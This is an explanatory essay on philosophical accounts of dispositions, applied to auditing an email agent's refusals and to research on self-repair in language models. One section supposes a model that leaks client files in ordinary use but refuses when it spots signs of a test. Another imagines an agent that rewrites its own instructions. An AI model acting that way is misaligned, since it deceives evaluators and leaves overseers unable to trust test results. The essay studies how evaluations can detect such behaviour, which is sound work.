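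In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the defence to Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. The trial judge found that the firm's complaints about her harshness with staff were genuine, but that sex stereotyping had also influenced the decision. The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely".

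The trial judge would have let proof that the firm would have made the same decision anyway limit only Hopkins's remedy. The Supreme Court allowed such proof to defeat liability, and lowered the standard from clear and convincing evidence to a balance of probabilities. Justice Brennan, writing for a plurality, took "because of" sex to mean that courts should consider all the reasons that contributed when the firm made its decision. Justice O'Connor thought that the firm broke the law only if sex was a but-for cause, but agreed that the firm had to prove it was not.

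Congress changed the rule with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee can now establish a violation of Title VII by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, even if other factors motivated the decision too. An employer is still liable if it proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor. The court can then declare that the employer broke the law, grant some injunctions and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote the employee. The Act did not alter the *Mt. Healthy* rule for constitutional claims like Doyle's.

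Same-decision proof amounts to showing, under the removal test, that the decision would have been the same without the unlawful reason. Employers offer it to answer a finding that the reason did play a part, so its success can't show that the reason played no part. Even if Hopkins's manner with staff would have been enough to delay her partnership, the stereotyping may still have helped delay it. It makes sense for the proof to affect damages, which are meant to put people where they would have been without the wrong. But the proof doesn't show what the firm actually did to her. The evidence about that came from the partners' written comments and from what they told her.

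### The email agent

In the original run, the email agent declined because of the bank details, with the unlisted address in reserve. If Swain's account is extended from beliefs to decisions, the address was also a ground for the refusal, even though the agent never looked it up. Henson's notion of a fitness report fits the agent's readiness to refuse without the bank details. A company assessing its security wants to know about that readiness, but it is not why the agent refused. If the agent had applied both rules every time, the bank details and the address would have been operative together. A missing consent form that it noted but had no rule for acting on would be a reason it accepted but did not act on. If the agent had instead declined because the recipient's name looked foreign, again with the unlisted address in reserve, the company could truthfully tell him that the file would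 not have gone out anyway, which might limit what it owes him. That would not show that his name played no part, and the agent might still refuse the next person with a foreign-looking name whose address is on the list.

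## Finks, masks and mimics

Whether the email agent would refuse the next client with a foreign-looking name depends on its dispositions. A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances, even if they never arise. A glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) says that philosophers all used to accept the *simple conditional analysis* of dispositions, which holds that a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S were to occur. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a man is irascible if he would become angry when provoked.

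The removal test applies this analysis to reasons. We can call an agent *sensitive* to a consideration if it is disposed to change its decision when that consideration is absent. The stimulus is the removal of the consideration, and the response is a different output. A tester who sees the same output and concludes that the agent is not sensitive is assuming the simple analysis. Most philosophers who work on dispositions now think that analysis is false, and their counterexamples show several ways the test can go wrong.

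### Finks

C. B. Martin's counterexample to the simple analysis is an imaginary device called an electro-fink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains it with a wire that counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. An electro-fink on a dead wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it is live. On its reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would not conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is dead.

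Defenders of the analysis can reply that if the device takes a moment to work, the live wire should conduct briefly before it goes dead, as the analysis requires. If the device works instantly, they can say the case may be too far-fetched to tell us much about ordinary dispositions. Lewis answers by choosing a response that takes time, such as a current strong enough and sustained for long enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit-breaker can then serve as the reverse fink, because it lets the current start but cuts it off before it kills anyone.

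Another defence is that a thing that would lose its fragility when struck was never fragile. Lewis replies with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. The sorcerer has not changed the glass, but if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The glass is a perfect duplicate of others from the same production line. They are fragile, so his glass must be fragile too, and the sorcerer's dispositions protect it rather than its own. Lewis assumes here that dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature share them.

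### Masks, antidotes and mimics

A mask leaves a disposition in place but stops it from showing. In an example from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, packing material protects a fragile glass. The packing doesn't alter the glass, but it blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Bird calls such things antidotes. He also describes a pile of uranium with a safety mechanism that lowers boron rods to absorb the radiation if it reaches a critical point. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, uses this example to show that we must say which object has a disposition, because the uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction but the uranium together with the lowered rods is not.

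A mimic produces the typical response in something that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example, the Hater of Styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears it struck. The dish would end up broken if struck, although it doesn't seem fragile. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* repeats a similar example, in which an iron cooking pot is attached to a grenade that would go off at the slightest knock.

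Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that a mask only has to make a response less likely or less extreme, as a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat. Suppose bubble wrap lowers the chance that a dropped glass will break to 50%. If the wrap masked the glass's fragility only when the glass survived, whether identical wrapping in identical conditions counted as a mask would depend on luck. On Turyn's account, a fallback rule that fails once in a thousand requests is still a mask.

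Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing dispositions more specifically. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and it would break then. They deny that it is disposed to break when simply struck. Turyn objects that the description would have to exclude endless possible masks. He adds that if the laws of nature leave some outcomes to chance, even a complete description of the circumstances would not guarantee the response.

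David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead say that a thing is disposed to respond if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. This explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. It also suggests a better removal test, in which a tester removes the personal data from requests to many different recipients and counts how often the decision changes. If the email agent sends the edited files to approved addresses but still refuses to send them elsewhere, the approved cases show its sensitivity to personal data, even though the fallback rule hides it in the others.

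### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis kept the idea of a conditional but changed what it holds fixed. He assumed that every disposition has a *causal basis*, which is a property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. The molecular structure of a glass might be the basis of its fragility. On his reformed analysis, a thing x is disposed at time t to give response R to stimulus S if and only if x has an intrinsic property B at t, and there is a later time t′, such that:

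1. if x were to undergo S at t and keep B until t′,
2. then S and x's having B would jointly cause x to give R, and
3. they would be an *x-complete* cause, meaning that they would include every intrinsic property of x that helps to cause R.

B has to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie's. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who picks on him gets hurt because he has a very big brother. The disposition responsible for this belongs to his brother.

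The first clause deals with the reverse fink, because the live wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons when touched, and so it counts as live. The ordinary electro-fink causes no problem either, because the dead wire does not yet have the property that would make it conduct.

The second clause excludes properties such as a glass's colour, which the glass might keep when struck but which would not help break it. The third excludes a glass that has only half of what fragility requires and would gain the other half when struck.

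The analysis gives the wrong result for both masks and mimics. It implies that the packed glass is not disposed to break, because the glass would keep its molecular structure and still survive the blow. It also implies that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break, because the dish would keep the structure behind its distinctive sound when struck, and that structure would help to cause the breakage by attracting the Hater.

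Lewis thought such cases raise questions about what particular words mean. "Fragile" seems to require that a thing break through a direct and standard process, which excludes the Hater. "Lethal virus" has no such requirement. We call HIV lethal even though it weakens its victims' defences and other infections then kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension in Lewis's treatment of masks. He suggests saying that the packed glass is disposed to break only without its packing. But an unpacked duplicate is disposed to break when struck, and Lewis relied on such duplicates to show that the sorcerer's glass is fragile.

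People who study the email agent need both kinds of meaning. A company that wants to keep its files from leaving can use "refuse" as we use "lethal", and count a refusal by any route. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent refuses *because of* personal data needs a stricter sense, which counts only refusals that come about through the agent's response to the data.

Schlosser tries to extend Lewis's approach to cover masks. For finks, he asks what would happen if the stimulus and the causal basis affected each other only by jointly producing the response. This rules out the sorcerer, who removes the basis because of the stimulus. For masks, he likewise supposes that the stimulus affects the response only by working with the causal basis. In the email case, we imagine that the missing data can affect the decision only through the personal-data rule, which we can do by freezing the fallback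 rule at its actual value.

### Finked and masked sensitivity

When the tester removes the personal data, the email agent's personal-data rule correctly stops firing. The rule is as sensitive as before, but the fallback rule masks this by producing another refusal. The fallback rule is also a mimic, because it makes the agent behave as if it objected to sending the edited file on privacy grounds, when the agent's judgement about personal data would not have led it to refuse.

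A finked sensitivity requires a different kind of agent. Suppose the agent can rewrite its instructions and treats a client file without personal data as a sign of tampering. When it opens such a file, it deletes the personal-data rule and adopts a new rule that refuses every request. Removing the data therefore destroys the sensitivity the tester wanted to measure.

A lack of sensitivity can also be finkish. Imagine an agent that refuses to send any client file, regardless of its contents. When it opens the edited file, something about the format prompts it to download the company's latest privacy policy, which allows it to send files without personal data. It then sends the file, but it was not sensitive to personal data until the test began.

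| Agent | Sensitive part before the test | Sensitive part after the removal | Decision after the removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no backup | Present | Unchanged | Sends the file | Sensitivity shows |
| Has a fallback rule | Present | Unchanged | Refuses | Sensitivity masked, refusal mimicked |
| Rewrites its instructions | Present | Destroyed | Refuses | Sensitivity finked |
| Ignores personal data | Absent | Absent | Refuses | No sensitivity |
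| Downloads a new policy | Absent | Created | Sends the file | Finkish lack of sensitivity |

Three of these agents refuse after the removal, so a tester who records only decisions cannot tell them apart. Someone who can inspect the agents could check for the personal-data rule before and after the removal.

Lewis also describes a glass that, when struck, would lose the basis of its fragility and gain a different one. It would break, as the simple analysis predicts, but the breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before. The email agent's refusals are similar, because a different rule produces the refusal in the second run. The main difference is that the agent has both rules from the start.

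A test has to keep the backup frozen while leaving the sensitive part of the system free to respond. Holding fixed everything intrinsic to the system is too much, as Lewis shows with the glass. If the glass's intrinsic character did not change at all when it was struck, it would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Similarly, a researcher who froze every internal value of a neural network would see no effect from removing anything.

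As with reasons-responsiveness, evidence that an agent is sensitive to bank details does not show that they led to a particular refusal.

### Can a thing mask its own dispositions?

The sorcerer and the packing are outside the glass, but a fallback rule is part of the agent, and some backups are part of the same neural network. Choi denies that anything intrinsic to an object can fink or mask its dispositions. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, support him with a glass made of a material that hardens when struck. They think it more natural to call this glass non-fragile than fragile with a built-in fink. Choi tests for a disposition by asking whether any perfect duplicate of the object, under the same laws of nature, obviously has it. Every duplicate of this glass would harden too, so a duplicate could break only if something outside it interfered.

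The same question arises in a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. If people sometimes add wrongly, what makes it true that they are following the rule for addition? One answer is that they are disposed to add correctly, but something occasionally masks this disposition. Handfield and Bird reject this answer in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* because at least some of the interfering dispositions are always intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent.

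Lewis took the opposite view of the hardening glass. His reformed analysis allows an object to have two opposite dispositions at once, such as a finkish disposition to break when struck and an ordinary disposition not to. Randolph Clarke also accepts intrinsic finks. Such cases can be persuasive when the object contains the part that normally gives things the disposition. Ashwell, in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. Turyn tries to stay neutral, but gives drunkenness as a plausible example because it is an intrinsic state that interferes with some of a person's capacities. Kittle, in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), argues that only some dispositions are open to intrinsic finks.

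Choi's test clearly implies that the email agent is sensitive to the personal data. A perfect copy dealing with an approved recipient would refuse if the data were included and agree if it weren't, so the copy obviously has this sensitivity, and the original must have it too. The agent's fallback rule is intrinsic, but it hides the sensitivity only when the address is unlisted, and whether the address is listed is a fact outside the agent.

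The dispute matters more when a backup works in all circumstances. Suppose a later part of a neural network always compensates fully when researchers switch off an earlier part. No copy of the network would change its output, so on Choi's view the network as a whole is not disposed to respond to the loss. Clarke could say that the network is disposed to respond, but that its later part masks this disposition.

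Both could agree about the earlier part by itself, because the later part is outside it. Turyn makes the same distinction between a glass, whose fragility the wrapping masks, and the glass together with its wrapping, which is not disposed to break. Researchers can therefore describe a component's sensitivity without deciding whether intrinsic masks exist. But they must decide where the component ends, which is as difficult as finding the boundaries of Fischer and Ravizza's mechanisms.

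### The dispositional reply to Frankfurt

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have used finks and masks to defend PAP, the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Earlier philosophers had said that people are able to do whatever they would do if they chose to. Critics answered that a man in a coma might walk if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe the newer proposal this way: people are able to do something if they are disposed to do it when they try or have some other suitable motivation. Vetter and Jaster argue that this proposal has some of the same problems as the older one.

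On this view, Jones is like the sorcerer's glass. Black would stop him from voting for the Democrat, but that does not show Jones lacks the ability to do so. Fara says Black stands ready to *mask* the ability, while Vihvelin treats Black as a fink. She adapts Lewis's reformed analysis by asking what Jones would do if he chose differently and kept the intrinsic properties his ability depends on. Smith says we should ignore Black because he is only "a standby cause" with no effects of his own in the actual case. If they are right, Jones could have done otherwise, and Frankfurt has not refuted PAP.

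Cohen and Handfield accept that this may work when the intervener is outside the agent. They object with another of Frankfurt's examples, the willing addict. She takes a drug regularly because she wants to, and may not know that she is addicted. If she stopped, her craving would force her to take it. She seems as responsible as Jones, but her addiction is part of her. If intrinsic masks are impossible, she has no disposition to refrain for the addiction to mask. Smith then has to give up PAP or deny that she is responsible.

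Smith might reply that the addiction is not part of her real self. Cohen and Handfield think this assumes what he needs to prove and creates a problem with the *unwilling* addict, who struggles against his craving and fails. If the willing addict can resist, so can the unwilling one, although he seems blameless. Hsiao defends Smith, arguing that their criticism depends on a debatable assumption. Someone who accepts intrinsic masks can also reject the first step of their argument, but still has to explain why the two addicts differ in responsibility.

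Whittle distinguishes *global* abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from *local* abilities to do something in particular circumstances. Ben is an excellent swimmer, but he is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. He has the global ability to swim but lacks the local ability to swim while tied up. Since whether he is to blame depends on the local ability, Whittle thinks we should also ask whether Jones can do otherwise *with Black's device present*, and he can't.

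Smith can object that the ropes affect Ben, but the device does nothing to Jones. Whittle replies that inactive things can affect what people are able to do, as an inactive pacemaker does. She also imagines an oven with a built-in mechanism that would blow it up if someone switched it on. Nobody ever switches it on, so the mechanism stays inactive, but the oven still can't cook dinner.

She also doesn't think that responsibility requires the global ability. In another version of the story, Black leaves the device in Jones's brain for life and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By coincidence, Jones always decides as Black wants. Jones would fail whenever he tried to do otherwise, so he lacks even the global ability, but he still seems responsible for what he does.

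Others have challenged different parts of the proposal. In *Dispositions, Abilities to Act, and Free Will* (2009), according to its PhilArchive abstract, Clarke grants that one kind of capacity to act is a disposition, but argues that this leaves the main questions unresolved. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Yishai Cohen argues that Vihvelin's position is incompatible with cases that have the same structure as Jones's but in which an intervener stands ready to *give* someone an ability.

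Whittle's distinction helps clarify what people mean when they ask whether the email agent could have leaked the file. The agent has the global ability to send files but lacks the local ability to get a client file past an active filter. Both would be true whether it refused because of the bank details, the unlisted address or the client's name.

### AI capabilities and propensities as dispositions

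Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. Capabilities vary with how demanding a task is, while propensities vary with the incentives in a situation, such as whether the user seems vulnerable or whether anyone appears to be monitoring the system. They represent a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given the situation's relevant features π and the system's properties θ.

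To measure a disposition, researchers specify the system they are studying and the features of the situation that might influence its behaviour. They define a way to measure those features that doesn't depend on the system's results, then vary them. For arithmetic, they might vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying each sum requires. The result is a curve showing where the system begins to fail, much as engineers can measure fragility by finding the force at which an object breaks.

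Voudouris and colleagues think that current evaluations measure performance instead of dispositions. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, usually produce an average score. In red-teaming, people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour and report the worst examples. To show what is wrong with an average, Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone testing a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate that might melt and a hand that might flinch. Five respond, so the tester records the tea's temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the number depends on which indicators the tester happened to have and does not measure temperature.

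More sophisticated statistics don't necessarily help. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that, without a separate theory of what makes questions hard, "difficult" just means that many systems failed. A system's estimated ability can also change when researchers add other systems to the comparison, even though its actual ability stays the same.

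Voudouris and colleagues also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half tried to measure something with a contested or undefined meaning. Fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons. Benchmarks also need questions that people can mark, so they cannot measure abilities beyond human competence. Some behaviour is too dangerous to test directly. For this, they propose extrapolating from safe tasks with a similar structure, but acknowledge that finding such tasks is the main scientific difficulty.

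Masks are most relevant to Voudouris and colleagues' complaint that it is often unclear whose disposition an evaluation measures. A model behind a filter may never produce harmful text even though it is disposed to. They compare the model to a fragile glass in a protective box, and warn against confusing the glass with the glass and box together. They recommend that evaluations always cover the system that people use, and that safety evaluations examine the underlying model more thoroughly.

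They say that researchers can measure dispositions without interpreting a model's internals. This is useful for predicting behaviour, but it limits what an auditor can learn about past decisions. The equations for the email agent showed that an agent that skips its fallback rule can have the same outputs as one that always applies it, in which case their curves would also be identical.

### When a model recognises a test

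Suppose a model leaks client files in ordinary use but refuses when it finds signs of a test, such as an obviously invented client name. The model seems to have a finkish disposition, which in Lewis's words "would straight away vanish if put to the test". Whether "fink" is the right word depends on what we count as the causal basis of the leaks.

If the basis is the network's parameters, "mask" fits better. Training has set the parameters, and reading a test question does not normally change them. The same network would leak the file an hour later if the signs of a test were missing. A fink would have to change the parameters, which could happen over a longer period if developers discovered the leak during a test and retrained the model to stop it.

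The basis might instead be a temporary pattern of activity that forms while the model processes a request and leads it to send the file. Signs of a test would be a fink if they erased this pattern, and a mask if they left it in place but caused another part of the network to block its effect. Outputs alone can't show which has happened, because the model refuses either way. Its refusal also mimics the behaviour of a model that reliably protects client files.

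Philosophers who reject intrinsic masks can still say that this model is disposed to leak. The model's tendency to react to signs of a test is intrinsic, but the signs are outside the model. A perfect copy in ordinary use would be disposed to leak, so the model under test is too.

Voudouris and colleagues' method lets researchers describe the model without choosing between "fink" and "mask". They list signs of monitoring among the incentives that researchers should vary. Suppose the model leaks 2 files in 100 when there are signs of a test and 30 in 100 when there are none. An average of 16 would describe neither situation. The company needs the second figure, but to get it, testers have to produce requests that the model does not treat as tests, which is hard if they don't know which signs it has learned to use. A few leaks during testing would not prove that the signs had no effect, because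 a mask can make a response less likely without preventing it.

The removal test can introduce such signs by accident. A client file with its bank details stripped out may look artificial, and a model that refuses whenever a request looks like a test would then refuse for that reason. The tester would have added a backup that did not exist in the original run. Testers can check for this by replacing the bank details with realistic information that isn't personal, such as product codes, so that the edited file looks as natural as the original.

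## Self-repair inside neural networks

Instead of editing the client file, a researcher with access to the network can ablate the components that process the bank details. But self-repair by other components may then hide the loss. Researchers disagree about what those other components were doing before the ablation. If they were idle, they resemble Frankfurt's intervener, Black, but if they were already affecting the output, the comparison fails and the result of the ablation needs a different explanation.

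### Attention heads and the name task

Each attention layer in a language model contains several attention heads that work in parallel. When the network processes a token, each head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then gathers information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Researchers say the head *attends* to those tokens. The head then adds its result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 144 heads.

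After the last layer, the network turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head adds to the logit of a particular token. This amount is the head's *direct effect*, and it leaves out anything the head does by changing what later components read.

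Much of the research on self-repair uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers measure the margin, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In GPT-2 small the margin averages 2.57, at which "Mary" is about 13 times as likely as "John".

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises and builds on their findings. Earlier heads carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence. Three later heads, the *name movers*, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight more heads, the *backup name movers*, contribute more when researchers remove those three.

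The three name mover heads together add 2.52 directly to the margin. But when Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, the margin fell by only 0.28, to 2.29. Anyone who judged the heads by this ablation would think they hardly mattered.

### The Hydra effect and other kinds of repair

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, because it would also disrupt later layers that relied on it. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage than that. In the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

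Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. But Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

McGrath and colleagues noticed two kinds of change after the ablation. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. At other times, a late MLP layer that had been lowering the leading token's score lowered it less. They illustrate the difference with a toy network whose output is y = x + f, where x is one component's output and f is the response of the rest of the network. In an ordinary run, x equals the input u.

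- *Self-repair:* f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u if a researcher sets x to 0. The output is u either way.
- *Erasure:* f is always −x. The output is always 0.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged under both self-repair and erasure. With self-repair, the component originally produced the whole output, and something else replaces it after the ablation, which is a case of preemption. With erasure, another part cancelled the component's contribution before it reached the output. An ablation with no effect can therefore mean either that the component produced the whole output or that it contributed nothing to it.

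In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved the study of self-repair from whole layers to single attention heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.3.

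Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. In some cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the network predicted the right token more confidently without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this, and they identified two.

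One form of self-repair comes from LayerNorm, a step in which the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows, without any other component taking over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

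The other mechanism is partial erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the first component, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the network seems to have repaired the other 0.7x. Similarly, someone who loses a £100 bonus taxed at 70% is only £30 worse off, although nobody has given them £70. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer, and the neurons responsible varied from text to text.

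They also suggest, more speculatively, that many heads can do the same job and that a later head does it only if an earlier one hasn't. In support, they report that the backup name movers move names in some other texts even when nothing is ablated. The backups also start moving names in the name task if researchers feed them the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. "Backup" may therefore describe what a head does on one kind of sentence rather than what it is for. However, some other types of head don't seem to undergo self-repair, so the suggestion can't apply to the whole network.

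### Finding what takes over

Gong and colleagues developed a way to find the components that become important after an ablation. The researcher must first supply a *primary set* S, such as the three name movers. The method then scores each remaining head u in three steps:

1. Remove u from the intact network and measure how much the logits change.
2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and measure how much further the logits change.
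3. Subtract the first result from the second.

The score is comp(u) = E(δz given S removed) − E(δz), where δz is the change in the logits caused by removing u. E measures the size of that change, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact network assigns high probability. A head scores zero if removing it has the same size of effect with or without S, even when that effect is large. A backup should have a high positive score.

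Gong and colleagues justify comparing the two states with a proposition, which they prove using another toy network. Its output depends on q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is 1 if the backup is working and 0 if it is not. While q is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever b is, so switching off the backup or adjusting it slightly doesn't change the output. These measurements therefore can't distinguish the backup from a component that appears nowhere in the expression. Removing the primary set reveals the difference, because the expression then equals b.

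So a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part to someone who measures each component separately in the intact network. The proof shows only that such a network is possible, and it doesn't rule out finding the backup in other ways, since anyone who can read the expression will see that it contains b.

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues checked their ranking of the other 141 heads against the eight known backups. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact network reached 0.665. The top of the ranking was less accurate than the 0.941 may suggest, because only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups.

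General damage, rather than the loss of these particular heads, could have caused the result. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for groups at a similar depth whose removal did similar damage and shifted the output by a similar amount. Removing the 16 closest matches gave an average of only about 0.40, so the backups' growth depends on which heads are missing.

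LayerNorm doesn't explain the growth either. With its divisor held at the original value, the known backups kept about 80% of it.

Some measurements of the intact network scored much higher than 0.665. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlated with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name gave 0.96, though this requires knowing in advance what a name mover does. Neither result contradicts the proposition, because the backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant. But they show that an auditor may be able to find likely backups before ablating anything.

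### What the backups contribute

The table shows how much the margin falls when Gong and colleagues remove heads separately and together.

| Heads removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so testing one head at a time would miss nearly half of the damage. With all eleven removed, the network still favours the right name by a margin of about 1.27, so other parts of the network also favour that name.

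The table also shows that removing the eight backups reduces performance slightly more than removing the three name movers. These ablations don't show which group is the backup. The evidence for that comes from the heads' direct effects in the intact network, where the name movers add 2.52 and the backups only 0.57.

Freezing the backups shows that they do some of the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at the values they had in the intact network, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Adding this to the original drop of 0.28 from simple ablation gives the name movers an effect of about 0.85, three times as large. That is still much less than their direct effect, because the researchers left the rest of the network free to respond. Freezing the eight heads that the new method ranked highest lowered the margin by 0.90,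 compared with an average of 0.27 for random groups of eight, although the random groups varied widely.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether their method improves explanations of the network. A *circuit* is a set of components that researchers think produces a behaviour. The test leaves the circuit's heads working normally and replaces every other head's output with its average. Removing the name movers should then have the same effect in the circuit as in the full network, and the circuit's *incompleteness* is the difference between the two effects.

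The circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads cut this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. A simpler method, which ranked heads only by how much they mattered after the removal, cut it further to 0.18, although only one of its eight heads was a known backup. A circuit can therefore pass this test without containing the parts that take over.

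The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues tried four kinds of primary heads with three sets of prompts each, and compared their scores with a separate measure of how much repair each head carried out. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads they selected did more damage than removing random ones. The auditor must also find the primary set first, so they can't use this method by itself to identify which components produced a decision.

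### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to repair damage are not responding to it. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether simple factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

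They adjusted the core gradually instead of deleting it. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, which favours neither verdict. The dose, λ, describes where the neuron's value lies between these points:

- λ = +1 leaves the neuron at 3, its ordinary value for the true statement.
- λ = 0 sets it to 2, which removes the difference between true and false.
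- λ = −1 sets it to 1, its value for the false statement.

For any value v, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the original value. Setting the neuron to zero, a common ablation, gives λ = −2 in this example. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron past its value for "false". If the model is reading the false statement, the same ablation gives λ = +2 and doubles the signal for "false". Replacing a neuron's output with its average usually brings λ closer to 0, but λ still differs from one pair of statements to the next, so researchers who use these methods don't control how much of the signal they remove.

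Ahmad and colleagues then studied 81 *directions* that come after the core. A direction is a small unit, such as a single neuron, that writes a fixed pattern to the residual stream. At each dose, they replaced the direction's value with the one it would have for the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. This fall is the direction's contribution, E. It approximately followed a straight line:

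E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and γ measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a *relay* if γ is positive, because it passes the signal on, and a *counterweight* if γ is negative, because it contributes more as the signal weakens.

In 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight in Google's Gemma model had an own value of −0.195 and a γ of −0.653. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.85 in the intact model, lowers it by about 0.20 at λ = 0, and raises it by 0.46 at λ = −1. Someone who ablated the core and saw this direction's contribution rise by 0.65 might conclude that a backup had switched on. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the ablation had only reduced an opposition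 that was already present.

They argue that a backup that switches on would stay at its usual level until the signal became weak enough, and then rise. To look for this, they fitted lines to three doses and predicted the contributions at two others in between. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Directions also tended to respond more strongly when their input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes. The researchers could calculate this alignment without running the model, so the match supports their view that the connection exists before any ablation.

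In GPT-2 small, they adjusted two of the name movers and studied ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with a negative γ. The strongest by far was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the network is about to predict.

### How far the dose account reaches

Most of this evidence comes from one true/false task with the answer read at one position, and the work is a preprint. The evidence doesn't show how self-repair behaves when a model writes a long answer or plans a series of actions. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be very different elsewhere in the network.

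They acknowledge that their tests do not single out a straight line. A slight curve predicted the intermediate doses better. Once λ goes below −1, the responses usually level off and the law no longer holds, yet some ordinary ablations fall in that range.

Each point on their lines is an average over hundreds of pairs of statements, so a line could rise smoothly even if a direction switched on sharply at a different dose for each pair. Looking at one pair at a time would show whether this happens.

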